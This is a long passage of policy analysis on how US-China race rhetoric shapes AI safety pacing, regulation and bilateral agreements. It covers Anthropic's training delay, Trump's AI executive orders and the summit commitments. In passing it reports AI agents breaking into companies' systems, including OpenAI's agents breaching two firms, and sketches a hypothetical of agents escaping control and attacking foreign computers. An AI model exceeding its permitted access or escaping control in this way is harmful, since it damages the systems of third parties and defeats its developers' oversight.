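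*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that any slowdown by American companies should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes. If they slowed down more than that, he warned, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead, neglect the danger of losing control of AI, and perhaps dominate democracies militarily. To protect the lead, he asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

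Shultz objects that Amodei offered no evidence that Chinese developers are unconcerned about losing control. Amodei also wanted the government to crack down on distillation, which Shultz considers a commercial concern rather than a threat to national security. Commercial and national security pressures are hard to separate here, because a measure that keeps American technology from China also protects Anthropic from cheaper competitors.

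There is also no agreed way to measure the lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that America cannot simply stop, but points out that one country can have the best model while the other has more AI in its factories or better autonomous weapons. A limit on speed that depends on the size of the lead is therefore easy to evade, because a company that wants to hurry can choose the measure on which China is closest. Bauschard also notes that Amodei describes AI as something that might escape human control, but describes AI in China as an obedient tool of the state that built it.

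### Six weeks, or three days

In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again rejected a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing of the most capable models. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

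The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, his own rule about China would permit a delay four to nine times as long, but six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead over OpenAI or Google. He may want to save some of the lead over China for a more dangerous stage.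 Still, a company that delayed longer today would lose ground mostly to American rivals.

The delay also postpones dangerous capabilities by less than it seems to. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a median of only two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The figure is so low mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run can start later but with better methods.

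Delaying the use of finished models would slow AI progress more than delaying the start of the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept this wait throughout the period of fastest progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposed for the law, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures come from one very uncertain model, but the comparison between them is more reliable than any single number.

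Lifland would go much further and pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious about a deal. He would resume only if China refused and seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. So even this critic thinks the risk of a Chinese victory limits how far America can slow down, but he sees it as a reason to negotiate first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks America's advantage is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He criticizes Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry in order to improve its standards, which he says encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well.

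### OpenAI's shared limits

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They distinguished between commercial, national and human views of AI. Competition brings progress and choice, they wrote, and countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems, but people must stay in control. They therefore wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate.

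A shared limit would address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, because no company would fall behind if all of them stopped at the same point. The difficulty is determining whether a model has reached that point. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Kaplan replied for Anthropic that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The limits are still only a proposal, and OpenAI has not changed a release date because of them.

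### What would prove that rhetoric moved a date?

To show that national rhetoric sped up a release, an investigator would need the company's original planned release date, and messages or testimony from the time in which the people who changed it gave competition with China as their reason. A later speech would not be enough, because citing patriotism makes a company look better than citing market share. The investigator would also have to show that the company would not have moved the date for an equally strong American competitor.

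The closest known case is from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that rivalled OpenAI's best public one. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on X that the company would "pull up some releases". It released deep research less than a week later, though nobody has shown that this was one of the releases he meant. DeepSeek had evidently changed OpenAI's plans, but Altman spoke of it in commercial terms, calling it invigorating to have "a new competitor". An American rival had much the same effect in December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later.

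Washington's best-documented intervention in access to a model, however, was a brief restriction in 2026 on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep ...* (Seth, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said the aim was to protect infrastructure. Fear of foreign theft may also have contributed to Anthropic's training delay, since Amodei's first essay listed better security at AI companies as one way to protect America's lead.

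No publicly known case meets the test. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies rarely publish their internal arguments about release dates. Anthropic has argued that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment", and a company that believes this might hurry for national reasons without writing them down. Models built for the armed forces are more promising to study, because the armed forces have made speed a condition of purchase and cited the race as their reason. The embedded evaluators could also help if companies let them attend the meetings where staff argue about whether a model is ready.

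## Does the race justify weaker regulation?

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it saw little prospect of a law binding every developer. The usual argument against such a law is that America can't risk one while it is racing China. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters, he writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, believe that each month gained improves national security more than oversight could by removing dangers, so a country should win first and write the rules afterwards.

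### What people have used the argument for

The argument predates the chatbot boom. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, he warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. His notes for the hearing, which Abiri cites, included a further argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

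*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces how the technology industry has used the race with China since then. Liu drew on that work for an article in Transformer, which shows that companies have cited the race in support of many different requests. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Liu of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and its AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In that period Scale won a $249 million contract and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In its comments on the government's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and asked for new data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training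 data.

The AI Now Institute calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them support from their own government and possibly from other governments.

The best-known case of the race argument being used against a safety rule is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm, paid for a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses. The campaign may have added to the pressure on him, but the veto does not prove that the China argument worked.

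Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Hashim, a co-author of the paper, edits Transformer. Liu names CSET and RAND, which the same foundation funded, among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's drive to reach AGI before China, although readers might expect people with such a funder to blame industry for the race story and spare the safety advocates.

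### The order that waited 12 days

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because criminals could have used it to hack critical infrastructure. Officials then spent weeks negotiating an executive order that would set up a voluntary scheme for security agencies to test companies' most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the scheme. That week more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had urged him to go further and require government approval before release.

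Trump indefinitely postponed signing the AI and cybersecurity order on 21 May, the day he was due to sign it, when executives were already travelling to the ceremony. He told reporters "We're leading China" and said he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that". Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) also attributes the delay to a fear that the order could shrink America's lead.

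The press accounts that Kahn cites credit a last-minute campaign by David Sacks, who had stepped down as White House AI adviser in March. Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier in the week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. On the day of the signing he phoned Trump, as Elon Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly did. According to Politico, Sacks feared that voluntary testing would work as a licence in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could make it compulsory.

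Sacks believes in a race with China, but neither of those objections depends on one. Musk and Zuckerberg also run companies that compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. Trump gave the race as his reason, and it may have been his real one, but the people who lobbied him had other reasons to want the same result.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, after a postponement of only 12 days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies just two notable differences from the May draft. One was a minor change to the Commerce Department's role. The other cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had pushed for 14. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks may have won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". If BGR's comparison is right, the lobbying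 shortened the review by two-thirds but did not stop it.

Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The 30-day period comes before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. That part of the order does not authorise a compulsory licence.

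Officials had finished the details of the White House framework for testing AI models by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). AI agents had broken into companies' systems a few weeks earlier (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). In September the White House had still not published the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Groups on the left and right wanted it published, and most open-source developers had not been shown it (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). Developers cannot prepare for rules they have not seen, so the secrecy helps the large companies that have seen them.

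At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a White House pact promising independent audits and "robust internal controls". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the pact as a continuation of self-regulation. By the autumn, the government had more oversight of frontier models than in May, but companies could still decline it.

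### The Action Plan and the states

The order departed from the administration's earlier policy. On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks defended the decision after DeepSeek released R1, saying that Biden had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

The AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025 with more than 90 federal actions. At the launch, Trump said that "America is the country that started the AI race" and declared that America would win it, CIO Dive reports. The plan calls for agencies to remove regulatory barriers, speed up the building of data centres, buy more AI and discourage states from regulating it. It also calls for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, so it does not treat all testing as an obstacle.

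The administration and its allies in Congress have also tried to override state AI laws with federal law. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters of the ban warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban.

Trump then issued an executive order on a national AI policy in December 2025. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). By then California and New York had passed their own laws on frontier models. At the start of June 2026, members of both parties in Congress released a discussion draft that would create federal rules and temporarily override some state ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) still described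 the AI races as unregulated in any meaningful sense, and wrote that Washington had resisted the states' initiatives and left the problem to Congress.

Industry groups object particularly to a "patchwork" of state laws. The head of the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, argued that such laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". In *Response to WH Executive Order* (2026), the chief executive of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, a trade group, called AI central to American competitiveness and asked Congress for one federal standard. Complying with 50 sets of rules probably costs more than complying with one. But this is an argument for uniform rules, and a single federal law could be as strict as California's. Banning state rules without replacing them, as the House voted to do, is justified only if regulation itself is too burdensome in a race, which is a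 stronger claim.

Abiri argues that this claim holds only if three assumptions are true: that a lead lasts, that regulation slows companies down a lot, and that getting ahead quickly makes a country safer.

### How long does a lead last?

Abiri argues that leads are short, citing results from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. These percentages compare ratings that work like chess ratings, so they are hard to interpret directly. If the ratings were around 1,300, people would have preferred the American model's answer about 67 per cent of the time in January 2024 and about 53 per cent in February 2025. The gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 over 2024.

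If this trend had continued, China would have overtaken America in 2025. Instead, the best Chinese models were still some months behind in December 2026. The 2024 figures were misleading partly because the best models had little room left to improve on older tests such as MMLU, so weaker models could catch up on those tests while the leaders improved at harder tasks.

The newer evidence supports Abiri's view that leads are short, but it also shows that America has kept a short lead for years by repeatedly building better models, without ever getting so far ahead that China could not follow. This is a problem for anyone who wants to win first and regulate later. If the lead lasts only as long as the leader keeps hurrying, the leader never reaches a point where it has won and can safely stop to write the rules.

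Abiri gives several reasons why rivals catch up. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, many developers publish their models, and researchers take what they know to new employers. American companies had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion, yet the gap still narrowed. Those advantages may explain why it never closed completely.

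Releasing a model early can shorten a company's lead, because rivals can then distil it by training their own models on its outputs. Holding the model back for testing delays this slightly.

### How much does regulation slow companies down?

Abiri argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation, but his evidence for this is weaker. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms try out new products under supervision, and this cut authorisation times by 40 per cent. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the system. Both examples show that regulation delays firms less when the regulator is efficient, but neither compares regulation with having none, which is what the opponents of AI rules want.

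Some of Abiri's other evidence does not concern AI regulation. He introduces a survey of institutional investors as early data on AI rules, but the investors were discussing the market for digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. He also cites IBM's report that it cleared data for use 58 to 62 per cent faster, but this concerns the company's own record-keeping. Abiri concedes, too, that badly designed rules do harm. He cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, which America passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most.

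A more useful test is to compare the delay from a particular rule with the size of the lead, which Amodei estimates is rarely more than six to 12 months. The table shows how much of such a lead a wait before release would use up if all work stopped during the wait.

| Wait before release | Share of a 12-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (some companies' request) | 4% | 8% |
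| 30 days (the signed order) | 8% | 16% |
| 90 days (the May draft) | 25% | 49% |
| About 6 months (Baidu's ERNIE Bot) | 50% | 100% |

The 30-day American review would delay a developer little, because the developer can work on its next model while the government tests the current one. A compulsory six-month review, however, could take away much of a company's commercial advantage. The claim that regulation slows AI may be true of only some rules, so it cannot justify opposing all of them.

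Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for roughly six months in 2023 while they completed a compulsory security assessment, so Sacks was wrong to imply that Chinese companies face no such burdens. China has had binding rules for generative AI since that year. It dropped a plan to license every service, but developers still have to register their algorithms and respect "core socialist values". Most leading models later cleared the process within weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

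These rules show that a country can check models before release while its companies stay within months of the leader. But the rules are largely about political content, so they are not evidence that China tests for the dangers that worry American researchers.

The government may also restrict companies when there are no formal rules. At the time of the May postponement, the White House had reportedly blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. Kahn reports that it did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. Companies can plan around a published 30-day review more easily than around decisions like these.

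### Does speed make a country safer?

The third assumption Abiri disputes is that winning the AI race brings more security than racing takes away. He expects lightly regulated AI to worsen cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, to help people build biological weapons later, and eventually to produce systems that nobody can control.

Mythos is the best recent evidence that a lead can make a country safer. Anthropic shared the model with the government and a few companies whose software underpins much of the internet, so they could start finding and fixing weaknesses before attackers had a comparable tool. Trump's June order similarly tells officials to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities use such models for defence. But the benefit depended on Anthropic holding the model back, because releasing it to everyone on the first day would have given it to attackers at the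 same time as defenders.

OpenAI's experience that summer supports Abiri. After its agents broke into two other companies, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton of OpenAI told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026). It is hard to argue that speed always brings security when a leading developer has had to slow down to become more secure. Still, a law might not have prevented the breach, because regulators might have underestimated the model as OpenAI did.

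The dangers Abiri expects later are forecasts, so they are harder to test. But some of the safeguards he wants would hardly affect the race. One is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that someone who has used AI to design a pathogen cannot easily buy the material to make it. This rule would apply to companies that sell DNA and would not delay AI models.

### The best case for lighter rules

Abiri acknowledges that sacrificing regulation might be rational if a year's lead gave a country decisive advantages, such as breakthroughs in defence. Supporters of lighter rules can strengthen this point, because a short lead is worth more when AI improves faster. If capability, on some measure, doubles every six months, a country with a six-month lead has systems twice as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every three months, the same lead makes them four times as capable.

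A delay also erodes more of the leader's advantage when progress is faster. If all progress stopped for a 30-day review, the advantage would fall from 2 to about 1.8 in the first case and from 4 to about 3.2 in the second. Even after the review, the leader in the fast case would be much further ahead than the leader in the slow case was before it. Fast progress is therefore a good argument against long delays but not against a month of testing, especially since each new model would also be a larger and less predictable change from the last.

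A second argument is that regulation mostly burdens the leader. American laws on how companies train and test models bind American developers, while a Chinese developer can publish its model online without complying. The leader also reaches each dangerous capability first, so it has to discover problems that its followers can then read about. This is a serious objection to rules on development but a much weaker one to rules on use, because a hospital that must show its diagnostic software is safe has to do so wherever the software comes from.

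The third argument is that rivals may not reciprocate. If America slowed its research and China did not, China might take the lead, and the world would still face whatever dangers Chinese models posed. But many rules benefit the country that adopts them whatever its rivals do. Americans are safer if companies check that their models cannot easily hack American power stations, even if China tests nothing. Reciprocity matters most for limits on how capable AI may become, because they disadvantage a country much more if it adopts them alone.

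### The rules that fear of China has supported

Fear of China has also produced new restrictions, notably the controls on chip exports. New restrictions in 2025 were expected to cost Nvidia, one of America's most valuable companies, $8 billion of sales in a single quarter. Nvidia opposed the controls, so the arms-race framing cannot be just a way for the technology industry to get what it wants.

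People who agree that there is a race can still favor opposite policies and accuse each other of helping China. Biden's advisers wanted to deny China advanced chips. Sacks, who defines winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", thinks it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

National security was also an argument for the June order. According to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026), officials who feared AI-assisted cyberattacks largely prevailed in a debate that lasted months. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats the order as a break with the past. In the order, Trump boasted of refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" and also told agencies to protect American technology from theft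 by adversaries.

The race argument seems to affect which rules survive more than whether there are any. Controls on chips, protection against theft and tests for hacking can all be presented as defenses against a foreign enemy. The Justice Department went to court against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which doesn't fit that description. These are only a few cases, and Trump's officials also had political objections to Colorado's law that had nothing to do with China. But the June order has the same narrow focus. It covers models that are unusually good at hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen would not qualify for the new review on that ground. The Commerce Department evaluates some models for other risks, but only if their developers choose to share them.

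## Does race talk prevent agreement between the United States and China?

Amodei's plan for slowing AI down ends with an agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments. Critics of race talk fear that it destroys the trust such an agreement would need. A country that limits its AI is worse off if its rival secretly keeps going, so its leaders will accept limits only if they expect the rival to keep its word. When American leaders say they intend to win, Chinese officials have reason to treat an American safety proposal as an attempt to slow China down while America keeps its lead. American officials who think China is determined to win can dismiss Chinese proposals for the same reason. The two governments may then reject limits that would have made both countries safer.

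Edemilson Paraná argues in Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) that race narratives can become "performative", because if each side assumes that any restraint will let the other get ahead, speeding up seems rational to both. Beijing Review is a Chinese state magazine, and Paraná's examples of race talk are American. But he accepts that the rivalry is real and compares it to a security dilemma.

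### Chinese reactions to the slowdown debate

Chinese commentators read an American safety proposal this way in September 2026, after Amodei's first essay on pacing AI. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans calling for a slowdown and those rejecting one shared the aim of containing China. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," said Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the risk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge.

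Qi's article appeared in the Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party. Two days earlier it had published *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), which quoted Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that a winner-takes-all approach would make it harder to build common rules and could leave the major powers without basic safeguards.

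The Global Times chose these experts and publishes what the Party wants readers to hear, so the articles are poor evidence of what Chinese negotiators believe. The newspaper itself also measures China's progress against America's. Qi cited a Stanford report that put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, and presented American anxiety as a sign of Chinese success.

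The experts' reading of Amodei was also largely accurate, since his plan combined tighter chip controls with a slowdown that preserved America's lead. Chinese readers would have objected to those conditions however politely he worded them. That same month, Washington made a safety proposal without such conditions, which is a better test of the trust argument.

### What the two governments agreed

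U.S. and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political commitment, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it. Three days after the Lima statement, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed its Manhattan Project for AGI.

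Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), those meetings led to agreements to improve communication on AI risks, reduce some tariffs and extend a trade truce.

The details on AI came in September, during the argument about slowing down. On 13 September, Trump said that whoever won the AI race "wins". A week later, in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not part of the discussion. China accepted the proposal within a week.

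Xi's state visit ended on 25 September with eight outcomes, listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). In the seventh, the two countries set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with its next exchange in November. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

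*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts on AI, which were almost identical except that the American one called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump dislikes the word "artificial". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that Xi had agreed to the new term, but the Chinese text still said "AI". The two governments evidently did not need to use the same term to set up a hotline.

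Observers disagreed about how much the summit achieved. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that it ended without a formal AI agreement. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, also found no major breakthroughs, but reported that some experts valued the new working groups because they could stop problems from escalating.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump and Xi still met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen.

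Bessent announced the main result the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in two ways. In one, people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The first would rule out a missile defence system that fires on its own at incoming rockets, while the second might allow it.

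Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. This account is compatible with Bessent's but much less specific. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

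| Date | Commitment | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement, with no means of checking it |
| September 2026 | Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Agreed; no public account of the November exchange seems to have appeared |
| September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | Agreed; its staff and procedures are not public |
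| September 2026 | Military memorandum on crisis communication | The two sides had agreed to conclude it |
| November 2026 | People take part in major military decisions | Announced by Bessent, without details |
| November 2026 | Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent expected it |

None of these commitments is a treaty, and none requires either country to slow down, give up a system or allow inspections. Still, they show that the two governments can reach at least modest agreements while talking about a race.

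### Why rivals negotiate

Some scholars think that racing gives rivals a reason to negotiate. Countries that do not threaten each other have no need to limit each other's weapons, and a country that is competing hard may want to keep the contest from becoming ruinous. On the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the two also discussed nuclear arms with Vladimir Putin. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) described the discussion as something that might be a turning point in history or a quickly forgotten photo opportunity.

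The best-known example is the SALT I Interim Agreement, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, during the Cold War. It froze the number of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles for five years. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers, and the Soviet Union had about 1,600, including some under construction. The two governments signed despite poor relations. Less than three weeks earlier, Nixon had announced that American forces were mining North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships were docked. But each government was paying for a build-up that the other kept matching, so both could gain from a freeze.

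The United States and the Soviet Union could also check whether the other was keeping to their missile agreement, without having to believe its speeches. Most land-based missiles sat in concrete silos, which took a long time to build and which each side could photograph by satellite and count. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them, and a joint commission dealt with suspected violations.

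The agreement left out what satellites could not easily count, including the number of warheads on each missile. By 1975 the United States had put missiles with three warheads each in 550 of its silos. Those missiles carried 1,650 warheads, compared with 550 if each had carried one, without any increase in the number of launchers. The Soviet Union also fitted its missiles with multiple warheads, so the race continued in the number of warheads.

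Arguments about who was ahead did not stop SALT I, but they changed the next treaty. Senator Henry Jackson objected that SALT I's freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers, and Congress asked that no future treaty set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. SALT II, signed in 1979, set equal ceilings for both countries. The Senate never voted on it, because President Carter asked senators to put it aside after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December.

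### What is harder to check with AI

Satellites can see large data centres as well as missile silos, but a silo has one purpose, while the same data centre can train a weapon or recommend films. A fixed limit on computing power would also allow more capable models as software improved, much as the limit on missile launchers allowed more warheads. The promise to keep people involved in military decisions is even harder to check, because a missile in flight looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target.

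Contributors to Perry World House's 2025 collection broadly agree that traditional arms control does not suit AGI, but differ on what could replace it. According to the editors' summary, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are so entangled that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They therefore propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would make military AI recognisable through watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols. Companies would join to win government business and avoid being shut out of large markets.

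The weakness of this plan is that an army can use civilian AI, as the American military did with Claude in Iran. A government that wanted to cheat could show inspectors a few marked systems and run its real operations on unmarked ones.

Sarah Kreps is more hopeful about gradual openness. She suggests that governments could reveal their progress in steps, without opening their code to inspectors, by tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring how much energy data centres use. She acknowledges that a country that does this while its rival hides its progress could fall behind. Her argument that faster progress would make the great powers more secure depends on each being able to see roughly what the other has, and the editors question whether competitors would allow that. Miles Brundage, who considers the speed of the race dangerous, wants countries to adopt and verify strict safety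 and security standards. He asks for care in building AI more than for limits on its capabilities, so a leading country may find his proposal easier to accept, though someone would still have to check compliance.

Karl Mueller's chapter argues that governments act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I in 1972, they could use satellites to correct false beliefs about each other's missile silos. Governments that cannot see what a rival is building have to rely more on what its leaders say, so hostile speeches could do more harm to an AI agreement than they did to SALT I.

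James Fearon worries less about war between nuclear powers than about AGI helping small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The United States and China would need less trust for an agreement to limit this risk, because neither gains if terrorists learn to make a pathogen. Each has a reason to guard against that at home even if the other cheats, although a leak from either country could still hurt both.

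### Blocking agreement or narrowing it

Race talk has not blocked agreement so far, but it may have narrowed what the two governments are willing to discuss. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and the same could be said of the alert channel and the dialogue. The agreements leave each side's position in the race unchanged and do not cover chips or limits on capability.

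The rivalry itself could explain the lack of agreement just as well as race talk could. Even without such talk, the American government might want to keep its advantage in chips, and the Chinese government might refuse any limit that would leave it permanently behind. Separating the two explanations would require records showing that negotiators considered a proposal safe but dropped it because of how it would sound.

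The incident channel may provide better evidence, because it will work only if officials are willing to report embarrassing failures. Suppose an American company loses control of AI agents that start attacking computers in China. A quick warning could limit the damage, but it would also reveal that an American developer had made a dangerous mistake. Officials who see AI as a contest may wait until they are sure the other side will find out anyway. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A clear rule about what to report would make it harder for officials to delay.

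Whether the two countries reach agreements at all seems to depend mostly on their wider relations. Trump escalated a trade war in 2025, then spent 2026 repairing relations with Xi, and the new AI commitments came during this thaw, alongside tariff cuts and panda diplomacy. American race talk was prominent in both years and changed much less than relations did, so it cannot easily explain why these agreements came in 2026.

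This is a short period with few agreements, so the pattern could be a coincidence. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapses and the AI talks stop while the rhetoric stays the same, that will be further evidence that agreement depends more on the overall relationship between the two countries than on race talk.

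## How do international security documents frame AI?

Dozens of governments besides the United States and China have also written about military AI, at the United Nations (UN), at a series of summits and within NATO. Some of their texts present AI as a capability that armed forces should use responsibly. Others concern autonomous weapons, where governments disagree about what to prohibit. None of the main texts creates new legal obligations, and none describes AI outright as a contest that one side must win. Those that mention an arms race usually list it among the dangers.

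### A capability to use responsibly

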